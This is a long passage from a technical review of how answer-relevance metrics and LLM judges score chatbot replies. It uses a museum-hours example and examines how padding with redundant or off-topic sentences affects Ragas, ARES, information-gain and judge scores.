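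The scale is also coarse. A correct answer scores 1 whether it is followed by one irrelevant sentence or a long passage on the history of Lyon. Scoring by the share of relevant statements would separate these cases, giving 1/2 to the first and perhaps 1/50 to the second.

Averages on this scale are hard to interpret. A system would average 1 if all its answers were correct but padded, if it answered half the questions perfectly and declined to answer the rest, or if two thirds of its answers were perfect and one third were wrong. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting how often the judge gave each mark. When their system used five retrieved documents, 64% of its answers got 2, 32% got 1 and 4% got −1. Across all the settings they tried, 24% to 44% of answers got 1, so the judge found irrelevant material in a substantial minority of correct answers. The test set had only 50 questions,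 so each answer accounts for two percentage points.

It also lacked real reference answers and used ones that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote from the top five retrieved documents. The marks therefore partly measure agreement with that model, and a correct reply could get −1 where the model was wrong.

### Training a classifier

The last design replaces the general-purpose judge with a small model trained for this one task. *ARES* fine-tunes DeBERTa-v3-Large, which has about 300 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model receives the question, the retrieved passage and the reply as one text and labels the reply relevant or not relevant. Training it requires far more labelled examples than most teams can pay people to write, probably thousands, so ARES has a language model produce them.

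The procedure starts from the developer's own documents. A language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, reads a passage and writes a question together with an answer that the passage supports. ARES discards the question if a search with it doesn't return the original passage as the top result, since the question is then probably vague or badly formed. What remains are the positive examples. The negative ones come in two kinds, in equal numbers:

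- Weak negatives pair the question with an answer written for a different passage.
- Strong negatives pair it with an answer that FLAN-T5 has written to contradict the right one.

Suppose the passage is the museum's page of opening hours and the generated question is "Is the museum open on Mondays?" Reply A would be a positive example. Reply F, about Lyon's rivers, could be a weak negative if the collection included a guide to Lyon. "Yes, it opens at ten on Mondays" would be a strong negative.

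The strong negatives largely determine what the classifier learns. A contradictory answer normally addresses the question, so it is relevant in the narrow sense, but it is labelled "not relevant". The classifier therefore learns to detect wrong answers as well as irrelevant ones. One ARES example asks where a film character lived before committing two murders. The reply, "Los Angeles", is labelled 0 for answer relevance. The passage mentions the city, but the character goes there only after the murders.

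Neither kind of negative example includes padded correct answers or evasions, so the classifier would have to judge replies B and D from examples that only loosely resemble them. It would probably label reply A relevant, but it gives each reply only a yes or a no, with no finer score.

ARES uses these verdicts to score a whole system by the percentage of its replies that pass, then corrects that percentage with a small set of human labels, using a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the method measures the classifier's error on the labelled replies and subtracts it from the pass rate on the unlabelled ones. For example, the classifier might pass 80% of 5,000 unlabelled replies. If it passes 78% of 150 labelled replies and people pass only 72% of them, its pass rate is 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 74%. The method also gives a confidence interval,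 which for answer relevance was 6.1 percentage points wide on average in tests on real systems. With fewer than about 100 to 150 labels, ARES could not reliably tell similar systems apart.

The correction adjusts the average score but not the individual verdicts. When the researchers applied a classifier trained on ordinary search questions to a fact-checking task, where the expected reply is "supports" or "refutes", it labelled only 28.4% of the replies correctly. A classifier trained for that task got 78.5%. The corrected scores still put the test systems in nearly the right order, but the first classifier's individual labels were less accurate than random guessing, so a developer could not have relied on them to find the particular replies that had failed.

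### What the scores cost and what they capture

The table compares the designs. The scores for Reply A are illustrative. The last column uses three senses of relevance: being on topic, answering the question, and economy (containing little that the question doesn't call for).

| Design | Work for each reply | Reference answer? | Reply A | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of question and reply | two embeddings | no | 0.6 | topic |
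| Question regeneration (Ragas) | three generated questions, four embeddings | no | 0.79 | answering, but also repeated wording |
| Masked regeneration (SCORE) | one masking step, five questions, six embeddings | no | 0.60 | answering, with less weight on topic |
| Statement share (WinSyn) | one long judgement | yes | 1 | economy |
| Direct grade (Dong and colleagues) | one short judgement | yes | 2 out of 2 | correctness and economy |
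| Trained classifier (ARES) | one pass through a small model | no, but needs the source passage | relevant | correctness and topic |

Some prompts in the table include a reference answer, but the designs do not require one. LangCheck's grade uses only the question and the reply, and a judge could mark statements as superfluous without a reference. A reference makes it easier to decide what an answer needs, but if it is only "the museum closes on Mondays", a judge may dismiss a useful addition such as "but it is open on Tuesdays" as superfluous.

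Costs depend mostly on how many times a large model has to run. Datadog, a monitoring company that offers these metrics, advises customers in its *Ragas Evaluations* documentation to score only a sample of their traffic, because every evaluation runs on the customer's own account with a model provider. Most of the cost of ARES comes at the start, when it needs at least 150 human labels and several hours on a graphics processor with about 32 gigabytes of memory. After that, each verdict costs very little. With human labels to correct its percentages, the same classifier can still rank systems well on new kinds of questions or documents, but it fails after more drastic changes, such as a switch to another language or from text to computer code.

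The designs also differ in whether they give the same result twice. A trained classifier does, and so does a plain cosine if the embedding model stays the same. Question regeneration varies with what the language model writes, but averaging several guesses reduces the variation. If the similarity of a single guess typically varies by 0.10 between runs, the mean of three independent guesses varies by about 0.06 and the mean of five by about 0.04. A statement share can change when the judge splits the reply into statements differently, and a direct grade can jump by a whole mark on a borderline reply.

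Averaging doesn't remove differences between evaluating models, and these can be large enough to change which model's answers score higher. In SCORE's results, GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5's answers were nearly tied for relevance, at 0.69 and 0.68, when GPT-4o was the evaluator. When Qwen3-8B evaluated the same answers, GPT-4o's got 0.73 and Gemini's got 0.83. A relevance score from one of these tools is therefore meaningful only alongside the name of the evaluating model, and two scores are comparable only if the same model produced both.

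The shared name makes all this easy to overlook. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of such measures, has two entries headed "Answer Relevance". In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) scored the same system with metrics from four libraries, including Ragas, and observes that it is hard to know in advance how well a given metric will suit a given dataset.

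### A penalty that isn't in the formula

The documentation doesn't always help a developer choose. According to the current Ragas page, the metric penalizes answers that "include unnecessary details". The earlier page and the original paper also state that redundant information lowers the score. Other people have repeated the claim. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026), which is about analysing software vulnerabilities, puts it directly beside the formula.

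The formula uses the number of guessed questions, their embeddings and the embedding of the real question. It has no term for the length of the reply, the number of statements in it, or the share of those statements that the question calls for. Extra material can lower the score only indirectly, by leading the model to guess a different question. Mentioning the staircase and the sandstone does not lower Reply B's score if all three guessed questions are still about Mondays. If one of the three is instead about when the building went up, and its similarity to the real question is 0.30, the illustrative score falls from 0.79 to 0.64. The penalty therefore depends on which part of the reply the guessed questions are about, not on how much of the reply is superfluous.

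The claim about incomplete answers has better support, because a question guessed from half an answer tends to miss half of the original question. The metric's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a low score as a sign that the response lacks critical details or is only partially relevant, which is closer to what the formula can detect.

The test in the original paper couldn't have exposed the gap because Es and colleagues didn't create redundant answers for comparison. To get less relevant answers, they asked ChatGPT to answer each question "in an incomplete manner", then checked whether their metric gave the higher score to the answer that human annotators preferred. One of their two baselines had ChatGPT rank the answers, using a prompt that mentioned redundant information as a fault, but for their own metric they only prompted the model to generate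 a question.

The same paper has a formula that penalizes superfluous text, but it applies to the retrieved passages, not the reply. A model picks out the sentences in a passage that help answer the question, and the score is the number of those sentences divided by the total number in the passage. Applied to Reply B, the formula would give a score of 1/4.

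## Can uncertainty reduction be estimated from the text alone?

The belief-based measures need someone's probabilities, and the usual text-based tools don't measure belief. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the change in belief from the text. Its metric scores conversations in which a user is looking for information, and is meant to track how much the answers reduce uncertainty about what the user needs to know. The only model the metric uses is an embedding model.

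The ideal behind it is entropy reduction in its simplest form. Given a list of equally likely possible worlds, a reply rules out those it is inconsistent with, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of worlds before to worlds after. If 100 cities could be the answer and a reply leaves 25, it scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Repeating the reply rules out nothing more and scores 0. Ordinary conversation has no such list, so He and colleagues replace it with a cloud of uncertainty in embedding space and measure how much each reply shrinks the cloud.

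### From a reply to a score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Split the reply into sentences or bullet points of at least 12 characters.
2. Embed the question and each sentence, which gives *q* for the question and *z*<sub>i</sub> for the *i*-th sentence.
3. Give each sentence a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> equal to its cosine similarity to the question. Anything below 0.05, including any negative value, counts as 0.
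4. Update the precision matrix *J*, which records how much is already known in each direction of the embedding space.
5. Score the reply by the change in the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, a single number that grows as the cloud shrinks.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$J' = J + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma^2}\, z_i z_i^{\top}, \qquad \mathrm{IG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\det J' - \ln\det J\right)$$

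*J* starts as the identity matrix, so the uncertainty is initially equal in every direction. The noise term σ² is 0.25, so each sentence's weight is multiplied by four. In a longer conversation, *J* carries over from one turn to the next, and the gains add up.

The update comes from Bayesian linear regression, a standard method for estimating unknown quantities from noisy measurements. The model treats each sentence as one measurement of an unknown vector, taken along the direction of the sentence's embedding. In this model, the remaining uncertainty depends only on the directions and noise levels of the measurements, not on the measured values, so the score can be computed from the text alone. This also means that a sentence reduces the uncertainty by being about a topic, regardless of what it asserts about that topic.

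### A worked example

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the question's is (1, 0). The reply has three sentences. The first two are both "The museum is closed on Mondays", with embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the third is the fact about Lyon's rivers, with embedding (0, 1). All these vectors have length 1, so each sentence's similarity to the question is the first number in its embedding.

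The first sentence has a weight of 0.8, so it counts with a factor of 3.2:

$$J' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 3.2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 3.05 & 1.54 \\ 1.54 & 2.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant rises from 1 to 4.2, and half the natural logarithm of 4.2 is 0.72. The other two sentences follow in the same way:

| Sentence | Weight | Determinant afterwards | Gain |
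|---|---|---|---|
| Closed on Mondays | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.72 |
| The same again | 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.28 |
| Lyon's rivers | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |

He and colleagues prove that the metric always behaves like this. Their proofs rest on a formula for the gain from a single sentence:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{w}{\sigma^2}\, z^{\top} J^{-1} z\right)$$

Irrelevant material has a weight *w* of 0, so it adds log 1, which is 0. If the weight is small but not zero, the gain is small too. This depends entirely on the third step, where material counts as irrelevant if its embedding is unlike the question's.

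Neither the weight nor the term after it can be negative, so the number inside the logarithm is never below 1 and nothing lowers the score. Entropy reduction, by contrast, goes negative when a reply leaves people less sure. He and colleagues note that a model which also estimated the noise could become less certain when observations conflict, and they deliberately exclude this. If a chatbot says the museum is closed on Mondays and then says it is open on Mondays, it confuses the visitor, but its score goes up.

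Each repetition adds less to the score than the last, because *J*⁻¹, the remaining uncertainty, shrinks in directions that earlier sentences have covered. But the gain never reaches 0. A third copy of the sentence about Mondays would add 0.18, and ten copies would score 1.75, more than twice as much as one.

The same thing happened when He and colleagues built artificial conversations, such as a game of guessing a city from a list of 100, in which they could calculate the true uncertainty. On redundant turns, where the true gain is 0, the metric's gain fell but stayed above 0. The metric still ranked whole conversations correctly, with higher totals for those that kept introducing new information.

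### The museum replies

The table applies the formula to the six replies, using invented similarities. It assumes that all embeddings have length 1 and that the embeddings of Reply B's four sentences point in unrelated directions. The last column repeats the KL divergence for a visitor who starts at even odds. Its units differ from the formula's, so only the order of the replies can be compared.

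| Reply | Similarity to the question | Information-gain score | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 0.6 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| B (closed, plus three facts) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| C (staff off) | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| D (hours vary) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 |
| E (I don't know) | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| F (Lyon's rivers) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Different similarity values would change the scores, but B could never score below A, because B contains all of A and nothing lowers the score. B's bonus also depends on punctuation, because the same text written as one long sentence would produce only one embedding and one gain. A bare "No" is shorter than the 12-character minimum, so it would presumably score 0 even though it settles the question.

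A theorem in the paper helps explain why the two columns differ. It justifies the log-determinant by showing that a quantity of this form is an upper limit, up to some correction terms, on how much the sentences could reveal. A varied text can contain more information than a monotonous one, but only the similarity weights relate to whether it answers the question.

### Agreement with preferences

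He and colleagues tested the metric on pairs of conversations in which one is labeled as better, leaving out ties. They compared it with six LLM judges. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the preferred conversation.

| Method | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain metric | 84.0 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.9 | 65.6 | 69.8 |
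| DeepSeek R1 | 81.0 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76.5 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 76.5 | 64.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.1 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 72.3 | 65.3 | 70.8 |

The first two datasets come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). For MT-Bench, six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two anonymous models their own question and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *From Lists to Emojis*), so the 71.6% measures agreement with another language model, not with people.

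These results are strong for a method that needs no judge. The method also scored 100 MT-Bench pairs in 86 seconds on a laptop, while the judges took 132 to 633 seconds, including network delays. With a fixed embedding model, it gives the same pair the same score every time.

The metric's lead over the judges is less secure. He and colleagues report that random guessing on MT-Bench would vary by 3.2 percentage points, which implies a test of roughly 240 pairs. At that size, the metric's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 amounts to about five pairs. The scoring method also put the judges at a disadvantage. Each judge gave every conversation a whole number from 1 to 10 without seeing the other one, and equal marks counted as errors. The metric almost never ties because it produces decimals. He and colleagues acknowledge that showing the judges both conversations together might improve their results.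 All six judges date from 2025, and newer models might do better even without that change.

Zheng and colleagues found that, with ties again excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human votes on MT-Bench 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The metric's 84.0% is in the same range, but it measures agreement with the majority's choice, which is usually easier to match than one person's vote.

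### Truth

A high score doesn't imply that a reply is correct. He et al. state that confident but false replies can still count as reducing uncertainty. On UltraFeedback, the metric matched ratings of helpfulness better than ratings of truthfulness or honesty.

They also ran a test with pairs of statements that differed in one fact, such as a country's capital. With the default embedding model and settings, the true statement scored higher in about 66% of pairs. Raising the similarity weights to a higher power, which favours the sentences closest to the question, increased this to as much as 93%. With a larger embedding model, the true statement scored higher in nearly every pair under many settings. This is probably because "Germany" and "Berlin" often appear together in the text that embedding models are trained on, which places the true statement closer to the question. Such associations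 wouldn't help with a question about one museum's Monday hours. A measure of relevance in the narrow sense, which ignores truth, should score the true statement higher in only about 50% of pairs.

### Could length explain the agreement?

Longer replies usually contain more sentences, and every sentence with some similarity to the question raises the score. People also tend to prefer longer replies. In a set of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred replies averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In UltraFeedback, the averages were 198 and 175. A metric that only counted sentences would therefore probably agree with the labels more often than chance.

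He and colleagues don't report how well such a count would do in the main results or the appendices. Nor do they report agreement on pairs of similar length. The count matters as a baseline because *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) found that, in one set of comparisons involving the WebGPT model, always picking the longer answer beat every metric that had not been trained on human judgements.

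They do report results for a cosine-only version, which adds up one similarity per turn between the reply and the conversation so far. It agreed with the MT-Bench labels only 44.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always choosing the more common label. They conclude that the matrix update and its discount for repetition are essential. However, the cosine-only version lacks the discount and also doesn't add up gains over sentences, which means it has no tendency to favour a longer reply within a turn. We can't tell from the 44.5% which difference matters. Testing a version that adds up the sentence weights without the discount would separate the two.

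The choice of embedding model made little difference. On MT-Bench, a model with about 2 million parameters scored 80.3% and one with 4 billion scored 84.8%. On Chatbot Arena, both scored 66.1%. He and colleagues suggest that small models already capture the main directions of meaning. Much of the signal could also come from something any embedding model would pick up, such as how many different sentences a reply contains. The published figures fit both explanations.

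The judges' prompt told them not to reward answers simply for being longer. If the labels favour longer answers, that instruction would have somewhat reduced the judges' agreement with the labels, while the metric had no such restriction.

### What the padding test used as padding

To show that the metric doesn't just reward length, He and colleagues took 100 replies from UltraFeedback and appended three kinds of text. Irrelevant padding came from replies to unrelated questions. Redundant padding repeated parts of the reply itself. New on-topic padding came from other replies to the same question. At a padding ratio of 2.0, the added text was twice as long as the original reply, and the average score rose as follows:

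| Padding | Small embedding model (MiniLM) | Default embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.032 (0.5%) | 0.062 (1.2%) |
| Redundant | 0.111 (2.5%) | 0.069 (0.8%) |
| New and on topic | 5.697 (105%) | 6.589 (122%) |

The main text gives the MiniLM figures. Either column rules out the simplest concern, that any extra text raises the score in proportion to its length, but the test was easier than it looks.

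He and colleagues kept only irrelevant padding that had low embedding similarity to the question. The metric weights text by its embedding similarity to the question, so this padding was bound to have little effect on the score. The test included no padding that was on topic but unhelpful, such as Reply B's facts about the museum building, which don't help with Mondays. Chatbots that pad their answers are more likely to add this kind of text, and rarely switch to an unrelated subject.

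The redundant padding repeated sentences word for word, and it raised the score less than the published formula seems to predict. In the worked example, giving the sentence about Mondays three times instead of once raises the score from 0.72 to 1.18. The replies in the test started at around 5, and saying everything in such a reply three times should add at least 0.5, but the padding added only 0.1. The software may discard exact duplicates before scoring. The paper defines the evidence as a set, in which a repeated sentence would count once, but its printed algorithm has no step that removes duplicates. If the software does discard them, the test is weak evidence about padding that repeats the answer in other words.

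It is also unclear how much of the added on-topic text was new information. Other replies to the same question will often give the same answer in different words, and the paper describes a filter for relevance but none for novelty. Whether or not the text was new, adding more of it raised the score. With MiniLM, a reply 25% longer scored 24% higher, and one twice as long scored 67% higher.

That may be acceptable for He and colleagues' purpose, since someone asking for gardening advice could well want more of it. But for the visitor who asked only about Mondays, adding sentences about Tuesdays, school groups and the café would also raise the score. The score has no term for whether the question called for the added material, and padding cannot lower it.

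In *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Gorle, Yadav and Weissman propose reporting waste separately from new information, which they measure in bits. Their Token Waste Ratio is the fraction of a reply that is redundant given the conversation so far. The ratio would be high for a chatbot that keeps repeating itself from turn to turn, but it wouldn't count the sandstone front as waste, because that detail is new to the visitor.

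## Does true but irrelevant padding raise the score?

Whether padding raises the score depends on the kind of padding and on how the metric combines the parts of a reply. Irrelevant padding has nothing to do with the subject of the question, like a sentence about Lyon's rivers added to Reply A. Redundant padding repeats information already in the reply, such as "So there is no point in coming on a Monday." On-topic but unrequested padding adds new facts about the subject that don't help answer the question, like the three facts about the building in Reply B.

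Language models produce all of these even when nobody is trying to game a metric. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), or *Brevity* for short, classifies what replies contain, based on an inspection of 300 replies. It has separate categories for redundant information, irrelevant information and "additional helpful information", which is context that the user didn't ask for. Whether that context counts as padding depends on the user.

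*When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares model answers with accepted human answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design circuits. It classes 65.7% of the model answers as redundant and 69.1% as verbose, compared with 4.4% and 5.8% of the human answers. Its "redundant" category includes both overlapping and off-topic alternatives, so it doesn't separate redundant padding from irrelevant padding. The model answers typically contain the core answer surrounded by other material, as Reply B does.

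### Sums, maximums, means and minimums

Many metrics score the parts of a reply and then combine those scores. If the scores are summed and no part can score below zero, adding text can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. The same is true if the metric takes the maximum, because the best sentence is still there, but a minimum can only fall or stay the same.

A mean can go either way. If a reply has *n* sentences with an average score of *m*, and someone adds *k* sentences with an average score of *a*, the mean changes by

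$$\frac{k}{n+k}\,(a-m)$$

The mean therefore falls if the added text scores below the existing average and rises if it scores above it.

Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to the sentence about Mondays in Reply B and 0.1 to each of the three facts about the building:

| Way of combining | Reply A | Reply B | Metric that works roughly this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 | 1.2 | information-gain score |
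| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | Roberts's rule |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.3 | statement share, question regeneration |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 | Dong and colleagues' top mark |

The information-gain score of He and colleagues is a sum that discounts repetition. In their padding test, only new, on-topic text raised the score much.

Roberts's rule resembles a maximum because a reply is relevant if any part of it rules out an answer, whatever else it says. The match isn't exact, since two sentences can together rule out an answer that neither rules out alone. An LLM judge that only has to decide whether the reply contains an answer works in much the same way. Padding can raise a maximum only if an added sentence scores higher than the answer itself. If the metric is similarity to the question, "Many people ask whether the museum is open on Mondays" could do so without answering anything.

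On Dong and colleagues' scale, a correct reply loses the top mark if it contains one irrelevant sentence, but further irrelevant sentences don't lower its score any more.

The measures of belief change don't fit this scheme, because they depend only on the visitor's beliefs before and after the reply, and facts unrelated to the question don't change those beliefs.

Plain cosine similarity doesn't fit either, and it can rise when less relevant sentences are added. It compares the question with a single embedding of the whole reply. Suppose, as a simplification, that this embedding is the sum of the sentences' embeddings. Use the earlier similarities for Reply B, 0.6 for the answer and 0.3 for each fact, and assume that the sentences have nothing in common except their resemblance to the question. The whole reply then has a similarity of 0.63, slightly above Reply A's 0.60, even though each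 added fact scores lower on its own. This happens because the resemblance to the question adds up directly, while the unrelated parts point in different directions and add up more slowly.

Under the same assumptions, adding the irrelevant sentence about Lyon's rivers to Reply A lowers its similarity from 0.60 to 0.44. Real embedding models don't simply add sentences together, so these figures show only that irrelevant padding can lower the score even when on-topic padding would raise it.

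### Reply B under the two averages

The statement share falls from 1 for Reply A to 0.25 for Reply B. Most of the drop comes from the first fact about the building, which lowers the share to 0.5. The second fact lowers it to 0.33 and the third to 0.25.

The same three facts would lower the score much less in a long answer, although the reader would still have three unwanted sentences to get through. If a reply makes ten relevant statements about opening hours and then adds the three about the building, its share of relevant statements is 10/13, or 0.77. A team that compares chatbots on this score would therefore penalize padding most heavily in the ones that give short answers.

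A question-regeneration score is also a mean, but padding lowers it only if the model generates a question about the padding. Suppose a version of Reply B that names the museum scores 0.94 when all three generated questions are about Mondays. If one question were about the building instead, with a similarity of 0.45, the score would fall to about 0.77. With two such questions, it would fall to about 0.61.

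The penalty therefore depends partly on luck. If each guess has a one-in-four chance of being about the building, all three will be about Mondays in 42% of runs, and the padding won't lower the score. Adding more facts lowers the score further only if it makes guesses about the building more likely.

Redundant padding can even raise this score. Adding "The museum is not open on Mondays" to a bare "No" gives the visitor no new information, but it provides the words the model needs to reconstruct the question.

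### Padding that passes as relevant

The mean rises whenever the padding scores better than the reply it joins, so padding is most profitable for poor replies. Suppose a chatbot says, "No, it is closed on Mondays. The building dates from 1911." One of its two statements is relevant, for a share of 0.50. The chatbot then adds six loosely on-topic statements:

- The museum opens at ten on other days.
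- Last entry is at five.
- It closes earlier in winter.
- School groups should book ahead.
- The café keeps the same hours.
- Holiday hours are on the website.

If the judge accepts all six as relevant, the share becomes 7/8, or 0.875, even though the answer still includes the irrelevant date and tells the visitor nothing more about Mondays.

The gain depends on how lenient the judge is. A judge that accepts three of the six leaves the share at 0.50, and one that rejects them all lowers it to 1/8, or 0.125. A judge that closely follows Sutradhar and colleagues' rubric should reject most of the list. But "It closes earlier in winter" is about opening hours, and a visitor might want to know it. On-topic padding can raise the score because many such sentences are borderline.

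As a reply gets more padding, its share of accepted statements approaches the proportion of padding that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 80% of on-topic statements, a chatbot could bring almost any reply's share close to 0.8 by adding enough of them. Reply A already has a share of 1, so padding can't raise it, but the padded replies would get closer to it.

Redundant padding can work in a similar way. If Reply B repeats twice, in different words, that the museum is closed on Mondays, a judge may count each repetition as another relevant statement. The share of relevant statements then doubles from 1/4 to 3/6. A strict judge would mark the repetitions as superfluous, lowering the share to 1/6.

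### Do LLM judges prefer padded replies?

When an LLM judge grades the whole reply, we can't calculate how padding will affect the score, because the judge doesn't follow a fixed formula. Early judges had a clear bias toward longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of comparable quality, and sometimes preferred a long answer that was wrong. It also reports that reward models, which score replies during another model's training, learned to give longer replies higher scores even when the extra text didn't help.

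Replies that differ in length usually differ in other ways too, so a fair test has to keep the content constant. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges this way. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and then an expanded version with more detail but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Because the added text is redundant padding, the correct verdict is a tie.

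The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of +0.40 could mean that the judge chose the longer text 70% of the time and the shorter 30%, or that it chose the longer text 40% of the time and declared a tie in the other 60%.

A judge might also ignore content, so Soumik added 25 pairs in which the longer answer is better because it is more complete. Each pair consists of a thorough answer and a copy cut off at the end of a sentence after roughly 40% of its length. The full answers averaged 485 words. The table gives the results for both tests, with the bias score under three different prompts.

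| Judge | Bias, plain prompt | Bias, step-by-step reasoning | Bias, reasoning and criteria | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

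With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer text, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter text. All five usually recognised the complete answer. A judge that always picked the longer text would score 1.00 on this measure, so the result is weak evidence that Llama and the Gemini models recognise completeness. It is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, because it shows that they usually chose the longer text when it contained more of the answer.

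The negative results for GPT-4o and Claude do not clearly show a preference, because with 50 pairs, −0.04 is a difference of only two verdicts and −0.12 a difference of only six.

The other results are also harder to interpret because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept those pairs and counted votes by actual length, so in them a vote for the longer text was a vote against the padded version. Llama chose the longer text in 22 more pairs than it chose the shorter. Even if it chose the longer text in all 16 reversed pairs, the padded version would still lead by six among the other 34. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lead would be at least four. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reversed pairs could account for its whole preference for longer text.

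Soumik found a much larger bias towards formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 for Llama to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Padding formatted as a list might therefore gain from both its length and its formatting, though Soumik tested the two separately.

### Asking the judge to reason

In Soumik's test, GPT-4o and Claude became more favorable to padded answers when the prompt required step-by-step analysis before a decision. GPT-4o went from near neutrality to +0.26, and Claude from −0.12 to +0.06. With a prompt that also asked for scores on five criteria, including relevance, Claude reached +0.14. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough.

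That last prompt, run twice with the order of the replies swapped, also made some judges agree with human votes on MT-Bench more often. Claude's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0% and Llama's from 65.0% to 69.5%. All three also treated longer text more favourably than before. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could end up with a judge that rewards filler more than it did before.

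Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found a similar effect with smaller judges: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. They worked with summaries of documents instead of answers to questions. They appended fluent but redundant text to one summary in a pair and measured how the verdicts changed. They compared three ways of running the judge:

- It gives a verdict with a brief explanation.
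- It considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- It first writes notes with supporting quotations, which it can't change afterwards, and then scores the summaries from those notes alone.

The padded summary's share of wins rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the brief explanation, depending on the judge, and by 9 to 14 points with the four criteria, even though one of the criteria was conciseness. With the locked notes, it rose by at most 2 points.

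The padding also affected the explanations. In cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanation changed, on a scale from 0 (identical embeddings) to 1 (opposite embeddings). The average change was 0.14 to 0.18 with the brief explanation, 0.22 to 0.28 with the criteria and 0.08 to 0.11 with the locked notes. The share of explanations that echoed the padding, for example by praising a summary for its detail, was 30% to 55% with the brief explanation, 48% to 70% with the criteria and 15% to 26% with the locked notes.

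The evidence about explanations is weaker than the evidence about verdicts. Any change to a text can lead a judge to describe it differently, and a judge that calls a padded summary more detailed may just be describing its length poorly. Tapwal and colleagues describe detecting bias in explanations by checking which of two descriptions each explanation resembles more. If they used this method to count explanations that reflect the padding, chance alone could produce a figure near 50%. They also report no confidence intervals.

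Even so, the results show that a judge's stated reasons can mislead people who use them to check its scores. A developer who reads "this reply is more thorough" may think the longer reply contains more of the answer when it is only wordier.

### Newer judges and ordinary replies

Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and the judges in the summary study were small models even for that time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in March and April 2026. They found that on MT-Bench the correlation between the difference in length of two replies and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and concluded that length bias has become much less of a practical concern.

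That conclusion goes further than their test allows, because they used ordinary, unpadded pairs of replies. All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, so the two tests can be compared directly. The correlation is 0.0011 for Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for longer text in Soumik's pairs, and 0.0035 for Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned towards shorter text. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone commonly produces correlations of about 0.02, so neither figure differs meaningfully from zero. A near-zero correlation in ordinary replies evidently doesn't rule out a strong preference for filler when the content is the same.

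Norman and colleagues warn against treating length bias as solved, since they used only one prompt. They also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a significant omission because Soumik found that GPT-4o and Claude began to favour longer text only when the prompt made them reason.

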